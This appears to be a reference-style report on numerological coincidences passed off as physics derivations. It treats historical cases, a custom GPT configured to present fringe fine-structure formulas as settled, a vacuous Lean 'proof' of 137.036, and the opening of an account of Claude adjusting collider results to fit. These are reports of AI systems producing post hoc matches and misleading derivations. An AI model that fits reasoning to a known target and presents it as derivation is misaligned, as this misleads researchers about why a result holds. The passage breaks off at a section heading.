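# Numerical and algebraic coincidences presented as derivations by language models in theoretical physics

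## What separates a derivation from a numerical coincidence

In a derivation, a theoretical physicist starts from stated assumptions, such as a law of motion, and reasons step by step to a formula or a number. A numerical coincidence is an agreement between a formula and a measured or expected value that no such reasoning explains. An algebraic coincidence is an agreement between two expressions in the cases someone has tried, when nobody has shown why they agree. Both kinds have a long history in physics, and people have often mistaken such coincidences for discoveries.

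Language models have become a new source of coincidences presented as derivations. When a physicist asks for a derivation, a model sometimes returns the right formula, coefficient or curve with algebra that does not establish it. The physicist then has a correct answer but a false reason for believing it, which causes harm later when someone applies the same steps to a case whose answer nobody knows.

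A *derivation* is a chain of steps from stated assumptions that fixes the result without using the result as an input. The *target* is the value, formula or curve that people expect the result to match. A *post hoc match* is an expression or argument that a person or program chose, knowingly or not, because it agrees with the target. A *free choice* is anything the person or program could have changed to improve the agreement, such as a parameter, a factor, a convention, a dropped term or the form of the formula. An *independent check* is a test that the result could have failed and whose outcome did not influence how the result was built.

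### One constant, obtained twice

A perfectly black body at absolute temperature T radiates a power σT⁴ from each square metre of its surface. The constant σ is a pure number times k⁴/(h³c²), where k is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The units determine that combination but not the pure number, which is 40.8026. *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda, 2016) uses it as an example of an odd-looking number that turns out to follow from a theory.

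The derivation starts from Planck's law, which gives the power radiated at each frequency ν as 2πhν³/c² divided by (e^(hν/kT) − 1). Integrating over all frequencies gives the total power. Substituting x = hν/kT moves every physical constant outside the integral and leaves 2π times the integral of x³/(eˣ − 1) from zero to infinity. Expanding 1/(eˣ − 1) as e⁻ˣ + e⁻²ˣ + e⁻³ˣ + … turns that integral into 6 × (1 + 1/2⁴ + 1/3⁴ + …). Euler showed that the sum in brackets is π⁴/90. The pure number is 2π × 6 × π⁴/90 = 2π⁵/15 = 40.8026, and calculating it does not require the measured value of σ. Planck's law also fixes the frequency at which the radiation peaks, hν = 2.82 kT. Measuring the peak tests Planck's law independently, because the calculation of σ did not use the peak and the peak could have been at a different frequency.

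Suppose a physicist knows the argument from units and a measured prefactor of 40.80 ± 0.05, but has never seen Planck's law. She tries short expressions and finds that 15e (40.77), 13π (40.84) and 2π⁵/15 (40.80) all fit. She likes the last one best and writes a paragraph explaining that the 2 stands for the two polarisations of light, one π for the hemisphere of directions and π⁴/15 for "a standard integral". Her formula is correct, and her explanation happens to be correct too, but the match is still post hoc, because the same procedure would have led her to 13π and a paragraph explaining the 13 if the measurement had been 40.84 ± 0.01.

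A calculation can be a derivation even if the person doing it knows the target in advance. Suppose a student working from Planck's law forgets polarisation, gets 20.40, sees that he is off by a factor of two and looks for the mistake. Light has two polarisations regardless of the measured value of σ, so a reader can confirm the correction without knowing the target, and the repaired calculation is a derivation. If the student had simply doubled his answer "with the appropriate normalisation", he would have reached the same result without deriving it.

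### Why close matches are cheap

Agreement to four digits feels like strong evidence. How strong it is depends on how many formulas the searcher could have written down, and that number is usually much larger than it looks. (The arithmetic in this passage is the report's own.)

There are 21⁴ = 194,481 formulas of the form 2ᵃ3ᵇπᶜeᵈ in which each exponent is a whole number from −10 to 10. The inverse of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is 137.036. How many of the formulas should land within 0.01% of that value by chance?

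Logarithms make the expected number of hits easy to estimate. The logarithm of the product is a ln 2 + b ln 3 + c ln π + d. This is a sum of four evenly spread terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve, centred here on zero. An exponent spread evenly from −10 to 10 has a variance of (21² − 1)/12 = 36.7. Multiplying this by the sum of the squares of the four logarithms, 4.00, gives a total variance of 146.6 and a standard deviation of 12.1. The target's logarithm is 4.92, close to the middle of the curve, where the density is 0.0303 per unit of logarithm. A tolerance of 0.01% either way gives a window 0.0002 wide, so the expected number of hits is 194,481 × 0.0002 × 0.0303, or about 1.2.

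The same reasoning works for any family of formulas and any target:

expected matches = number of formulas × width of the tolerance × density of values near the target

Checking the list supports the estimate. The formula 32πe⁸/3⁷ = 137.027 falls inside the window, with an error of 0.006%, and 768e⁴/π⁵ = 137.022 falls just outside it. The much shorter e⁷/8 = 137.08 is within 0.03%. Outside the list, e¹⁷/(576π⁵) = 137.0359 agrees to better than one part in a million. No known theory gives any of these expressions a physical meaning.

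Requiring one more digit of agreement cuts the expected number of matches by a factor of ten. Adding one more constant to the recipe, with the same range of exponents, multiplies the number of formulas by 21. Adding the golden ratio and ln 2 to the four constants above raises the expected number of matches within 0.01% of 137.036 to about 500, and the closest of these typically agrees to a few parts in ten million. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) gives examples of published formulas for the fine-structure constant that use such ingredients.

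The rule covers arguments as well as numbers. Suppose a long calculation has sixteen places where a sign, a factor of two or a neglected term could plausibly go either way. It then has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible versions, and someone who adjusts it until the last line agrees with the target has searched among them. The finished text shows only one version and omits how many were possible, which the reader needs to know.

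The bell curve is an approximation, and people searching for formulas favour short ones over long ones. Amir and colleagues counted the short ones directly. Each expression joined three constants with two operations, such as multiplication, powers or logarithms. The constants were drawn from the digits 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant, the golden ratio and its reciprocal. This gives 14³ × 7² = 134,456 expressions, whose logarithms roughly follow a bell curve with a spike at zero. A random three-digit number matched at least one expression about 86% of the time. For a five-digit number the chance was 1.2%, but it rose to 42% when they added further constants named after mathematicians.

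Another control uses decoy ranges instead of a theoretical estimate. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* looks for the simplest expression in π, e and 1 that falls inside the measured range of a constant, then repeats the search for 300 neighbouring ranges that correspond to nothing in nature. If the neighbours have equally simple expressions, the match carries no information. In a search with four elementary functions, the real range for the strength of the weak nuclear force looked much like its neighbours.

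### Lenz's 6π⁵ and Good's questions

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence note in the *Physical Review*. He reported, without offering a theory, that the best measured ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was 1836.12 ± 0.05 and that 6π⁵ is 1836.12.

The counting rule shows roughly how surprised his readers should have been. 6π⁵ is 2 × 3 × π⁵, so no exponent exceeds 5, and there are 14,641 products of the earlier kind with exponents from −5 to 5. The expected number within 0.05 of 1836.12 is about 0.025, the same order of magnitude as the 1.2% from the direct count. A one-in-forty chance would be mildly impressive if the searcher had chosen this ratio beforehand. But a searcher can choose the target as well as the formula, and physics has many constants. Someone who tries forty of them, all of similar size and precision, should expect about one such match.

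More precise measurements ruled out 6π⁵ as an exact formula for the proton-to-electron mass ratio. In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good compared 6π⁵ with the best value of the late 1980s, 1836.152701 ± 0.000037, and found that they differed by some 900 standard errors. He tried multiplying 6π⁵ by a factor built from the fine-structure constant. The result, 1836.1507, was closer but still 54 standard errors from the measured value, and he remarked that the factor seemed to need a self-contradictory explanation. The Particle Data Group's reference value (2026) is now 1836.152673426 ± 0.000000032, which differs from 6π⁵ by about a million standard errors, even though 6π⁵ is still right to two parts in 100,000.

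Good used the word *numerology* without contempt, for the search for simple formulas that reproduce measured constants without a theory that yields them. He pointed out that some of it had led to real physics. Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of hydrogen light by fitting, and Niels Bohr later built his model of the atom to explain that formula. To separate good numerology from bad, Good proposed asking of any formula:

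- Did it agree with the measurements when its author published it?
- Does it agree with the latest ones?
- Has the agreement improved or worsened in between?
- To how many significant digits does it hold?
- How simple is it?
- How probable was it before anyone looked at the data?
- If it fits now, is it likely to go on fitting?
- Does it belong to a set of similar formulas that also fit?

He put rough numbers on several of these criteria. He counted a formula as consistent with a measurement if it fell within two standard errors, and as inconsistent if it fell more than three away. To measure simplicity, he ranked integers and operations by how readily physicists use them, partly from counts in two physics articles but largely by his own judgement, and converted the ranks into a complexity in decimal digits. A formula's score is its number of correct digits minus its complexity. A positive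 score means that the formula gets more digits right than its author put in by choosing it.

Good scored seven formulas for the proton-electron mass ratio. Four of them, including Lenz's and one of Good's own, were within experimental error when they were published, but later measurements ruled out all seven as exact. Only Lenz's had a positive score, with 4.7 correct digits against a complexity of 3.8, and Good judged that in 1951 it had been more likely than not to be correct. Since even that formula was ruled out, a high score is a reason to look for a theory but not a substitute for one.

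Another of the seven is A. F. Parker-Rhodes's value of 1836.1515, which is accurate to about six digits and which he supported with an elaborate theoretical argument. Good could not follow the argument. He suspected that Parker-Rhodes had first divided the measured ratio by 137π, noticed that the quotient was close to 1715/402, and then built an explanation that produced this fraction. Good could not confirm this because Parker-Rhodes had died. But he observed that people who did not understand the explanation would have found it far more convincing if Parker-Rhodes had produced it without first knowing the measured value. Most readers of a long calculation don't understand at least some of its steps, but they can use an independent check.

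### Koide's formula

Lenz's formula failed when the measurements improved, but Yoshio Koide's held up, and it remains the hardest such match to dismiss as luck. It relates the masses of the charged leptons, which are the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau. Koide proposed that the sum of the three masses, divided by the square of the sum of their square roots, is 2/3. For any three masses, this ratio lies between 1/3 (all equal) and 1 (one mass dwarfs the others), so Koide's value is exactly halfway.

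Since the electron and muon masses are known very precisely, the formula predicts the tau mass. Koide (2018), in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*, recalls that in 1982 the prediction was 1776.97 MeV, while experiment gave 1784.2 ± 3.2 MeV. The formula was off by more than two standard errors, which falls between Good's two thresholds. Ten years later, a measurement with an error of about 0.3 MeV matched the prediction. This was an independent check, because the measurement was made after Koide wrote down the formula and could easily have contradicted it. The agreement has held since. Saad (2026), in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations*, puts the current measurement at 1776.93 ± 0.09 MeV, less than half a standard error from the prediction.

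The Koide formula has no accepted derivation. Koide first reached it from a model in which leptons and quarks consist of smaller particles, and experiments have since ruled out that model's other predictions. The formula also seems to fit the wrong masses. It fits the pole masses, which are the ones experiments measure, whereas a relation derived from a quantum field theory normally holds between running masses, which change with the energy at which one evaluates them. The correction from one to the other depends on the logarithm of the particle's own mass, so it does not cancel in the ratio. With running masses taken at the mass of the Z boson, a common reference energy, Koide finds a ratio 0.19% above 2/3, far outside the error.

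Yukinari Sumino proposed in 2009 that another family of force-carrying particles might produce a second correction that cancels the first. Koide regards this as the right idea, though he lists serious defects in the original version and has worked on a modified one. No experiment has found the particles. In *A note on Koide's lepton mass relation*, Foot restated the formula geometrically, as a 45-degree angle between the vector of the square roots of the three masses and the direction in which all three are equal. He allowed that the formula's success might be just a numerical coincidence.

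Even serious attempts to explain the formula involve free choices. In the derivation that Koide reviews, he assumes an energy function for a new field, and the lowest-energy condition then gives 2/3 whatever values the function's main parameters take. The steps are sound, but it is unclear whether anyone would have assumed that particular function without knowing that 2/3 was wanted. *New sum rules of the Koide type* (Rivero, 2026) reports a related rule for three of the quarks that uses the inverses of the masses. For central mass values, its ratio reaches exactly 2/3 at an energy near 280 TeV. Quark masses change with energy, so the energy is another quantity that can be varied until the ratio equals 2/3.

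Two papers from October 2026 disclose how widely they searched for patterns that fit lepton data, which lets readers judge how much evidence a fit provides. Strumia (2026), in *A Texture of Leptons for the Koide and Alikhanov relations*, looks for simple numerical patterns in mass matrices, the tables of numbers that determine lepton masses and mixing, that reproduce Koide's relation and a newer one for neutrinos found by Ildar Alikhanov. One of his patterns came from a scan of a few thousand similar candidates, and he names the assumptions in it that he considers arbitrary. He concludes that the patterns are not a theory of lepton masses and that "their numerical success was achieved after exploring many possibilities". He also thanks ChatGPT and Claude for exploring many of them. Saad then searched more systematically, checking all symmetric neutrino matrices with whole-number entries from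 −5 to 5, and found 400 combinations of lepton and neutrino patterns compatible with the data. With so many combinations fitting the same measurements, the fit of any one of them is very weak evidence that it is correct.

### What a language model brings to this

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word fragment is, given the preceding text. Its developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text, including textbooks, research papers and web pages, which contains the famous constants to many digits, the standard results, and a good deal of numerology. Many developers then have the model attempt problems with known answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. If the training signal is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, a sound derivation and a lucky guess preceded by plausible algebra earn the same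 reward. Tests on benchmark problems have found right answers with faulty steps. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This often helps them reach the answer, but the reasoning is also generated text, and nothing in this kind of training guarantees that it records what produced the result.

The model usually has access to the target value. The user may state it in the prompt, as in "show that the coefficient is 3/8", or attach a paper or plot for comparison. If the problem is familiar, the model may have memorized the answer in training. A human numerologist would tire of trying expressions by hand, but a model can produce and discard variants of a factor or an argument in seconds, and the user may see only the one that matched the target.

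## Two computer-generated accounts of the fine-structure constant

The fine-structure constant, written α, measures how strongly charged particles and light interact. It equals the energy stored in the electrical repulsion between two electrons a distance d apart, divided by the energy of a photon, a particle of light, whose wavelength is 2πd. This ratio has no units and is the same for any d. Physicists usually quote its inverse, which has a recommended value of 137.035999177 ± 0.000000021.

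Nobody has predicted that number. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, has no equation that determines α, so its value has to come from experiment. Experimenters measure a quantity that the theory expresses in terms of α, such as the strength of the electron's magnetism or the recoil of an atom that absorbs a photon, and calculate α from the result. Two recoil measurements, from 2018 and 2020, gave values for 1/α of 137.035999046 ± 0.000000027 and 137.035999206 ± 0.000000011. These differ by more than five standard errors, so the tenth digit is still in dispute. Jentschura and Nándori (2014), in *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles*, reviewed decades of efforts to calculate α and concluded that a workable formula remains extremely elusive.

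The constant also changes with energy, which physicists call its running. Short-lived pairs of particles and antiparticles surround every charge and partly screen it. A high-energy collision probes closer to the charge, where less of the screening gets in the way, so the charge looks stronger. One common definition writes this as

α(q²) = α / (1 − Δα(q²))

where q² stands for the square of the energy involved and Δα collects the screening effects. At the mass of the Z boson, about 91 GeV, the inverse is 127.930 ± 0.008, according to the figures that Conigli, Djukanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Precision lattice calculation of the hadronic contribution to the running*, take from the Particle Data Group. That makes the force about 7% stronger than at low energy. (The definition written above gives about 128.9 instead.) The OPAL and L3 collaborations observed the running in collisions of electrons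 with positrons, as *On the extraction of α_em(m_Z²) at Tera-Z* (2025) notes.

Physicists can calculate the running, and their calculations can turn out to be wrong. Conigli and colleagues computed the quarks' share of Δα from the theory of the strong force, while other groups estimate it from collision data. Because the two methods start from different inputs, their results can contradict each other. The results roughly agree at the Z mass, but at around 1 GeV they differ by up to seven standard errors, a conflict Conigli's group describes in *Running of the Electroweak Gauge Couplings from First Principles* (2026).

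Running creates a difficulty for any formula made only of fixed numbers, such as 4π³ + π² + π, because such a formula does not depend on energy. Running stops below the mass of the electron, the lightest charged particle, so the formula's proposer can reply that the low-energy value is special. But that value also includes screening from all the heavier charged particles, so a formula for it would have to account for their masses.

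### Eddington's 136 and 137

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington became famous in 1919 for confirming that the Sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. From 1929 until his death in 1944 he tried to deduce the constants of nature by pure thought. Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, describes how he began with α. Eddington's first paper on the subject gave the inverse as

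16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136

which is the number of independent entries in a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns. Measurements favoured a value near 137. "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory," he wrote.

Measurements kept giving values near 137, so Eddington looked for a reason to add one to his earlier figure. He based the addition on the exclusion principle, a quantum rule about identical particles, which he took to mean that any two elementary particles in the universe are indistinguishable. His value for the inverse of the fine-structure constant was now exactly 137, and he said he had obtained it "by pure deduction".

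Eddington's colleagues could not confirm this correction without using the measured value. Wolfgang Pauli had already dismissed the 136 version as "romantic poetry, not physics". In *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, Durham (2006) finds that the constant is a starting assumption in Eddington's last book, unlike most of the book's other constants. The best measured value in the 1940s was 137.009. Today's value differs from 137 by about 1.7 million standard errors.

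Eddington also calculated the rate at which the universe expands and got 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). This agreed well with the accepted value of the time, and he took the agreement as support for his method. Astronomers now put the rate at around 70. A calculation from first principles that matches a measurement more than seven times too large was very probably influenced by that measurement.

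Later attempts used more sophisticated mathematics. Around 1970 the mathematician Armand Wyler combined the volumes of geometrical shapes connected with a five-dimensional wave equation into a formula whose inverse is 137.03608. This was well within the uncertainty of the 1969 recommended value, 137.03602 ± 0.00021, but it is about 4,000 standard errors from the current one. Jentschura and Nándori also report two objections that don't depend on better measurements. One critic found an incorrect coefficient in Wyler's calculation. Another argued that an additional scaling factor in the formula would destroy the agreement, so the match depends on a free choice to leave that factor out.

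### A chatbot built on ten fringe papers

The first account comes from a demonstration by Harry Collins, Hartmut Grote, Paul Newbury, Patrick Sutton and Simon Thorne, described in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They wanted to show how easily a language model can be made to present fringe physics as settled. Grote and Sutton, both physics professors at Cardiff University, chose ten papers about α from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. The team uploaded the papers to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own documents and instructions. It used the standard GPT-5.1 model without retraining.

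The model was instructed to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead a reader back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours and the set-up a few more, not counting preliminary runs. Repeated runs gave answers with much the same meaning, and using fifteen papers instead of ten made no noticeable difference.

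The two physicists then asked the altered version and ordinary ChatGPT five questions. The first two were whether a deeper law could explain α and whether a closed mathematical expression could represent it. The next two were whether α could be expressed using the Madelung constant, which describes the electrical energy of a salt crystal, and whether it could be derived from optimal packing, the problem of fitting spheres together as tightly as possible. The last was whether α was related to the golden ratio. Two experts scored the full answers for correctness from 0 to 10.

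Both experts gave the altered version 1 on the first question and 0 on the questions about closed expressions, the Madelung constant and packing. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question. The experts differed most on its answer to the first question, which one marked 6 and the other 10. ChatGPT had described α as unexplained but "likely derivable" from a deeper theory, whereas the experts' own answer was that we don't know yet. In a parallel test with ten papers and six questions on gravitational waves, the altered version similarly scored 0 to 2 and the ordinary one 6 to 10.

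The altered version's answers read like a literature review. They refer throughout to "the literature", which here means ten papers, and they describe the different expressions for α as independent but mutually consistent. A reader with a calculator can check that. The formulas they credit to these papers include:

| Formula or model, as the answers describe it | Value of 1/α | Distance from today's recommended value |
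|---|---|---|
| An electron modelled as a knot in spacetime | 136.85 | about 9 million standard errors |
| 360/φ² − 2/φ³, where φ is the golden ratio | 137.035628 | about 18,000 |
| (2 × 3 × 11 × 41 / 43) × π ln 2 | 137.035999078 | 4.7 |
| First of a pair of formulas in 2π and e | 137.035999037 | 6.6 |
| Second formula of that pair | 137.035999112 | 3.1 |
| 360/φ² − 2/φ³ + 1/(3φ)⁵ | 137.035999165 | 0.6 |

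The six values all differ, so at most one can be exact. Three of these formulas come from a single 2021 paper by Pellis. Offering several "exact" values for one number makes it more likely that one of them will remain consistent with the next measurement.

When Pellis's paper appeared in 2020, the recommended value was 137.035999084 ± 0.000000021. The formula with π ln 2, which the answer calls "absolutely accurate", matched it to within a third of a standard error. The recommended value has since changed, and the formula no longer matches it as closely. The answer also describes the measured constant as lying between the values given by the 2π and e formulas. That was true of the recommended value in 2020, but it had been false for about three years when the model generated the answer in November 2025.

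The last formula in the table still fits, and its construction shows how such a fit can arise. The first term, 360/φ², is 137.5078, which is too large by 0.4718. The second term subtracts 0.4721, which leaves the total too small by 0.000371, and the third term adds 0.000371. Each new term is chosen only to cancel the error left by the previous ones.

The Madelung answer repeats the third formula in the table, with −π ln 2 written as b₂(2). It suggests that α therefore originates in the electrical structure of crystals. But b₂(2), which equals −π ln 2 exactly, is a sum over a flat square grid in which each term is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, whereas electrical energy is inversely proportional to the distance itself.

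Ordinary ChatGPT answered that no valid closed expression for α exists, that there are only speculative numerical fits, and that any closeness to expressions in the golden ratio is coincidental. The same underlying model could therefore classify these formulas correctly, but its answer changed with the material and instructions that came with the question. When a researcher asks a model whether a draft's derivation is sound, the model's agreement is a poor independent check if the prompt already treats the draft as correct.

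The model followed its configuration, so the demonstration does not show how often an ordinary model invents such accounts unprompted. The test used only five questions, four of which name kinds of formula found in the ten papers. There were only two markers, and they could easily tell from an answer which version had produced it. The team also compared only two set-ups, so the marks cannot separate the effect of the papers from the effect of being told to believe them.

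The good marks also don't show that an unaltered model reliably spots bad physics. Collins and his colleagues asked a panel of ordinary models to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none flagged that the LIGO detectors could not have picked up such a heavy system. The status of α is a standard topic, and the models' training text contains the mainstream verdict on it many times, but no verdict on an invented discovery that they could repeat.

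### A machine-checked proof of 137.036

The second account came with an apparently much stronger guarantee. In October 2025, an amateur with no academic affiliation or physics doctorate announced in a thread on the Lean community's public chat that he had derived α from first principles. Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The thread belonged to PhysLean, a project that formalizes physics in Lean.

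His post listed axioms about a "substrate" underlying reality, including that it is unique, indivisible and timeless, and four more axioms connecting it to physics. From these he claimed to derive three families of matter particles, three colour charges (the charges of the strong force) and an inverse α of 137 at the grand unification scale. Many theories expect the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces to merge at this energy scale, usually put near 10¹⁶ GeV. He then added a correction of 0.036 to get the observed 137.036. He wrote that he had computed the correction from first principles rather than fitting it to data, and that Lean had checked every proof.

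About six hours later another member of the forum replied with objections. He started with the axioms about the substrate, two of which read:

```
axiom substrate_indivisible : True
axiom substrate_timeless : True
```

In Lean, the name before the colon is only a label, and changing it would not affect what Lean can prove. The program works with the statement after the colon, which here is `True`, a proposition that holds automatically and has no content. The first line therefore does not assert that anything is indivisible.

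He next criticized two axioms that appear to connect the number three with geometry. One is named after the Euler characteristic, a whole number that describes the overall shape of a space. It states that for every n equal to 3 there exists an integer equal to −6, but such an integer exists whatever n is. The axiom does not mention a space, and it would be just as true with 41 in place of −6. The other axiom has the same form, with 3 in place of −6.

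The same fault affects the main results in the original post. The formal version of "three fermion generations" states that exactly one natural number n_gen satisfies n_gen = 3. This is true because there is only one number 3, and Lean would also accept a "derivation" of four generations if the 3 were replaced with a 4.

The reviewer also pointed out that the final theorem was just a call to `simp`, Lean's automatic simplifier. A short proof is no fault in itself. But when the last step of a supposed derivation of α needs only simplification, the physics must already be in the definitions or the axioms. A toy example, not taken from the posted code, shows how this can happen:

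```
def base : ℚ := 137
def correction : ℚ := 0.036

theorem fine_structure : base + correction = 137.036 := by
  norm_num [base, correction]
```

The proof validly establishes that 137 and 0.036 add up to 137.036. The person who typed the definitions supplied both numbers, and the connection with electromagnetism comes from the theorem's name. If a new measurement gave 137.5, changing the correction to 0.5 would produce an equally valid proof. Eddington reached his answer in much the same way, by starting with a whole number and then adjusting it as needed.

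The post gives a formula for the correction, δ = N² × D × σ, but many combinations of three factors produce 0.036, such as 3² × 4 × 0.001. The formula would count as evidence only if something other than the target value determined each factor.

The account is inconsistent with the running of the constant, its change with energy. Screening by electrons alone lowers the constant's inverse by 2/(3π), or about 0.21, each time the natural logarithm of the energy rises by one. That logarithm rises by about 44 between the electron's mass and 10¹⁶ GeV, so electrons alone lower the inverse by about 9.4. The post allows a total change of only 0.036. The inverse already falls by 9.1 between low energy and the Z boson's mass, about 250 times as much as the post allows. Extending the standard formulas to 10¹⁶ GeV with only the known particles gives an inverse near 109. Starting from 137 at that energy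 and working down would give roughly 165 at low energy, rather than 137.036.

According to the post, Lean verified the correction against the running, using the equation δ = (β_eff/2π) × ln(E_GUT/m_e), where E_GUT is the unification energy, m_e is the electron's mass and β_eff is the strength of the screening. To obtain δ = 0.036, β_eff has to be about 0.005, whereas the electron alone contributes 4/3. Lean can confirm that such an equation holds for a suitable β_eff, but it has no information about which particles exist.

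The reviewer also wrote that the code looked very much like AI output and asked whether the poster had used a language model. The poster called all the criticisms valid, said he had made changes and asked for another look, but did not answer that question directly, so the reviewer's suspicion remains unconfirmed. The reviewer declined to look again and told him that the forum was not a place to post AI-generated content in the hope that someone else would verify or fix it.

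### What a proof assistant can guarantee in physics

A year later, in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) argued for much wider use of proof assistants in physics. They disclose that Tooby-Smith helped to start Physlib, the library that absorbed PhysLean, and that Sarra works for a company that builds formalisation tools. They also openly acknowledge the limits, and several of their warnings closely match the October 2025 post, although they do not mention it.

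If Lean accepts a proof that has no unfinished steps and uses only accepted axioms, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Formalisation has already exposed mistakes that human readers missed. For example, a widely cited 2006 paper gave a stability condition for a theory with two Higgs fields, and formalising it showed that the condition misses edge cases.

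A physical derivation must also meet two conditions that the program cannot check. The formal statement must express the intended physical argument, and its assumptions must suit the system in question. Krippendorf and colleagues, for example, define a particle as a positive mass and a velocity, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this energy is never negative. Lean checks that proof, but it cannot check whether ½mv² is the right expression for a particular particle, and the expression is wrong for a particle moving near the speed of light.

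The golden-ratio formula shows how far a formal proof can be from a physical derivation. Lean could certify that 360/φ² − 2/φ³ + 1/(3φ)⁵ agrees with 137.0359991648 to ten decimal places. The theorem would be correct, but it would be about arithmetic, not electrons.

Krippendorf and colleagues discourage putting physical assumptions into Lean's `axiom` command, which adds to the statements that Lean accepts without proof. If two such statements contradict each other, Lean can prove anything from them, including that 136 equals 137. They prefer to write assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem. A formal account of α would then have to be written as a theorem that if the inverse of α is 137 at the unification scale and the correction is 0.036, then the inverse is 137.036 at low energy. A physicist could easily see where the number came from, though writing an assumption as a hypothesis doesn't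 make it true.

They also warn about theorems whose names sound like physical laws but whose proofs only unfold a definition that already contains the result. They recommend testing definitions much as programmers test code, by proving that a definition reproduces known special cases, symmetries and limits. For α, a suitable test would be to prove that the same definitions and the known particles give an inverse between 127 and 129 at the mass of the Z boson, which is impossible in an account that allows a total change of only 0.036.

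According to Krippendorf and colleagues, language models are now very good at finding a proof once someone has written the statement, but weaker at choosing definitions. They can also produce formal code far faster than anyone can review it, and people become overconfident in the code because it compiles. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026, runs to 13 million lines. A reader can still learn what it proves, because the theorem is one short sentence about whole numbers and its terms have standard definitions. Physics results are rarely so easy to state. Their meaning may depend on dozens of definitions, conventions and approximations, which someone has to read. In the October 2025 case, the reviewer found the main faults by reading the statements and did not need to dispute any proof step.

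Approximations need special care because physicists often drop small terms without writing down how small they are. To formalize such a calculation, they have to state what it approximates and, if they claim a level of accuracy, bound the error. This makes it much harder to discard a term just because the answer looks better without it. Few physicists work this way yet, and most calculations they now do with language models are still ordinary algebra and computer code that no proof assistant has checked.

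## A collider calculation in which Claude adjusted results to fit

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, as it worked through a research problem in particle physics and wrote the paper. The paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), came out in January. In March Anthropic published his account of the work, *Vibe physics* (2026), as a guest post. Schwartz had picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he was well placed to notice when Claude had reached a plausible result in a draft by adjustment.

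### The C-parameter and its shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, and each turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Sometimes one of them first radiates an energetic gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, which makes a third jet. The C-parameter condenses the shape of such an event into one number. Physicists work out what share of the momentum flows along each of three perpendicular axes, call the shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and calculate

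C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

The shares add up to 1. Two back-to-back jets have shares of 1, 0 and 0, so C is 0. An event that sprays particles evenly in all directions has three shares of 1/3, so C is 1.

Three momenta that add up to zero lie in a plane, so one share is zero and C is 3λ₁λ₂, which cannot exceed 3/4. It reaches 3/4 when the particles have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees. A first-order calculation includes at most three particles, so its distribution of C has a finite height just below 3/4 and is exactly zero above it. Physicists call this point the Sudakov shoulder.

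Real events can exceed 3/4 because further radiation can leave the plane. If the out-of-plane share is a small number λ, the formula gives C − 3/4 = (3/2)λ. Radiation within the plane has no effect at this level.

The second-order calculation allows a fourth particle, but its result near the shoulder is useless. With c = (8/3)(C − 3/4) as a measure of the distance above it, the result contains the term

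(α_s/2π) × K × ln² c

in units of the step's height. Here α_s is the strength of the strong force, about 0.118, and K = 17/3 reflects how strongly the quark, antiquark and gluon radiate. At c = 0.01 the term is already 2.3, and at c = 0.0001 it is 9. It grows without limit as c approaches zero, and each further order of the calculation brings two more powers of the logarithm.

Resummation means finding the pattern in these terms and adding up the whole series. The series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … shows why this helps. At x = 9, some of its terms exceed 1,000 in size, but the sum is e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. Schwartz wanted the C-parameter curve at next-to-leading logarithm (NLL) accuracy, which includes the largest and next-largest logarithms at every order.

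To find the pattern, physicists use a factorization formula. It splits the probability of an event into a hard function for the production of the three energetic particles, a jet function for the splitting inside each jet, and a soft function for low-energy gluons. Each function has its own characteristic energy. In a collision at 91 GeV with c = 0.04, these are 91, 18 and 3.6 GeV respectively. The large logarithms come from the ratios of these energies. All the later results depend on this formula, so an error in any factor affects the whole calculation.

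### Text prompts and 110 drafts

Schwartz first asked the leading models for the complete paper in one prompt, and all of them failed. He then set rules for a supervised attempt. He would give Claude only text prompts, edit no files himself and paste in no calculations of his own, but he could paste in work by the models GPT and Gemini. The three models drafted and merged a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through it in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read and write files and run programs, and saved a summary of each task for later use.

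The first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours. After three days Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The whole project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and 110 drafts, and Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising it.

One early success was a comparison with EVENT2, an established program that simulates collisions at first and second order. Claude compiled it and wrote the analysis scripts, but had trouble with factors of 2 and histogram bin widths. After a few tries, the calculated curves matched the simulated ones. Schwartz does not say whether Claude found the right factors by working out how the program counts events or by trying versions until the curves matched. If it did the latter, the agreement was not an independent check.

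### Curves and bands that looked right

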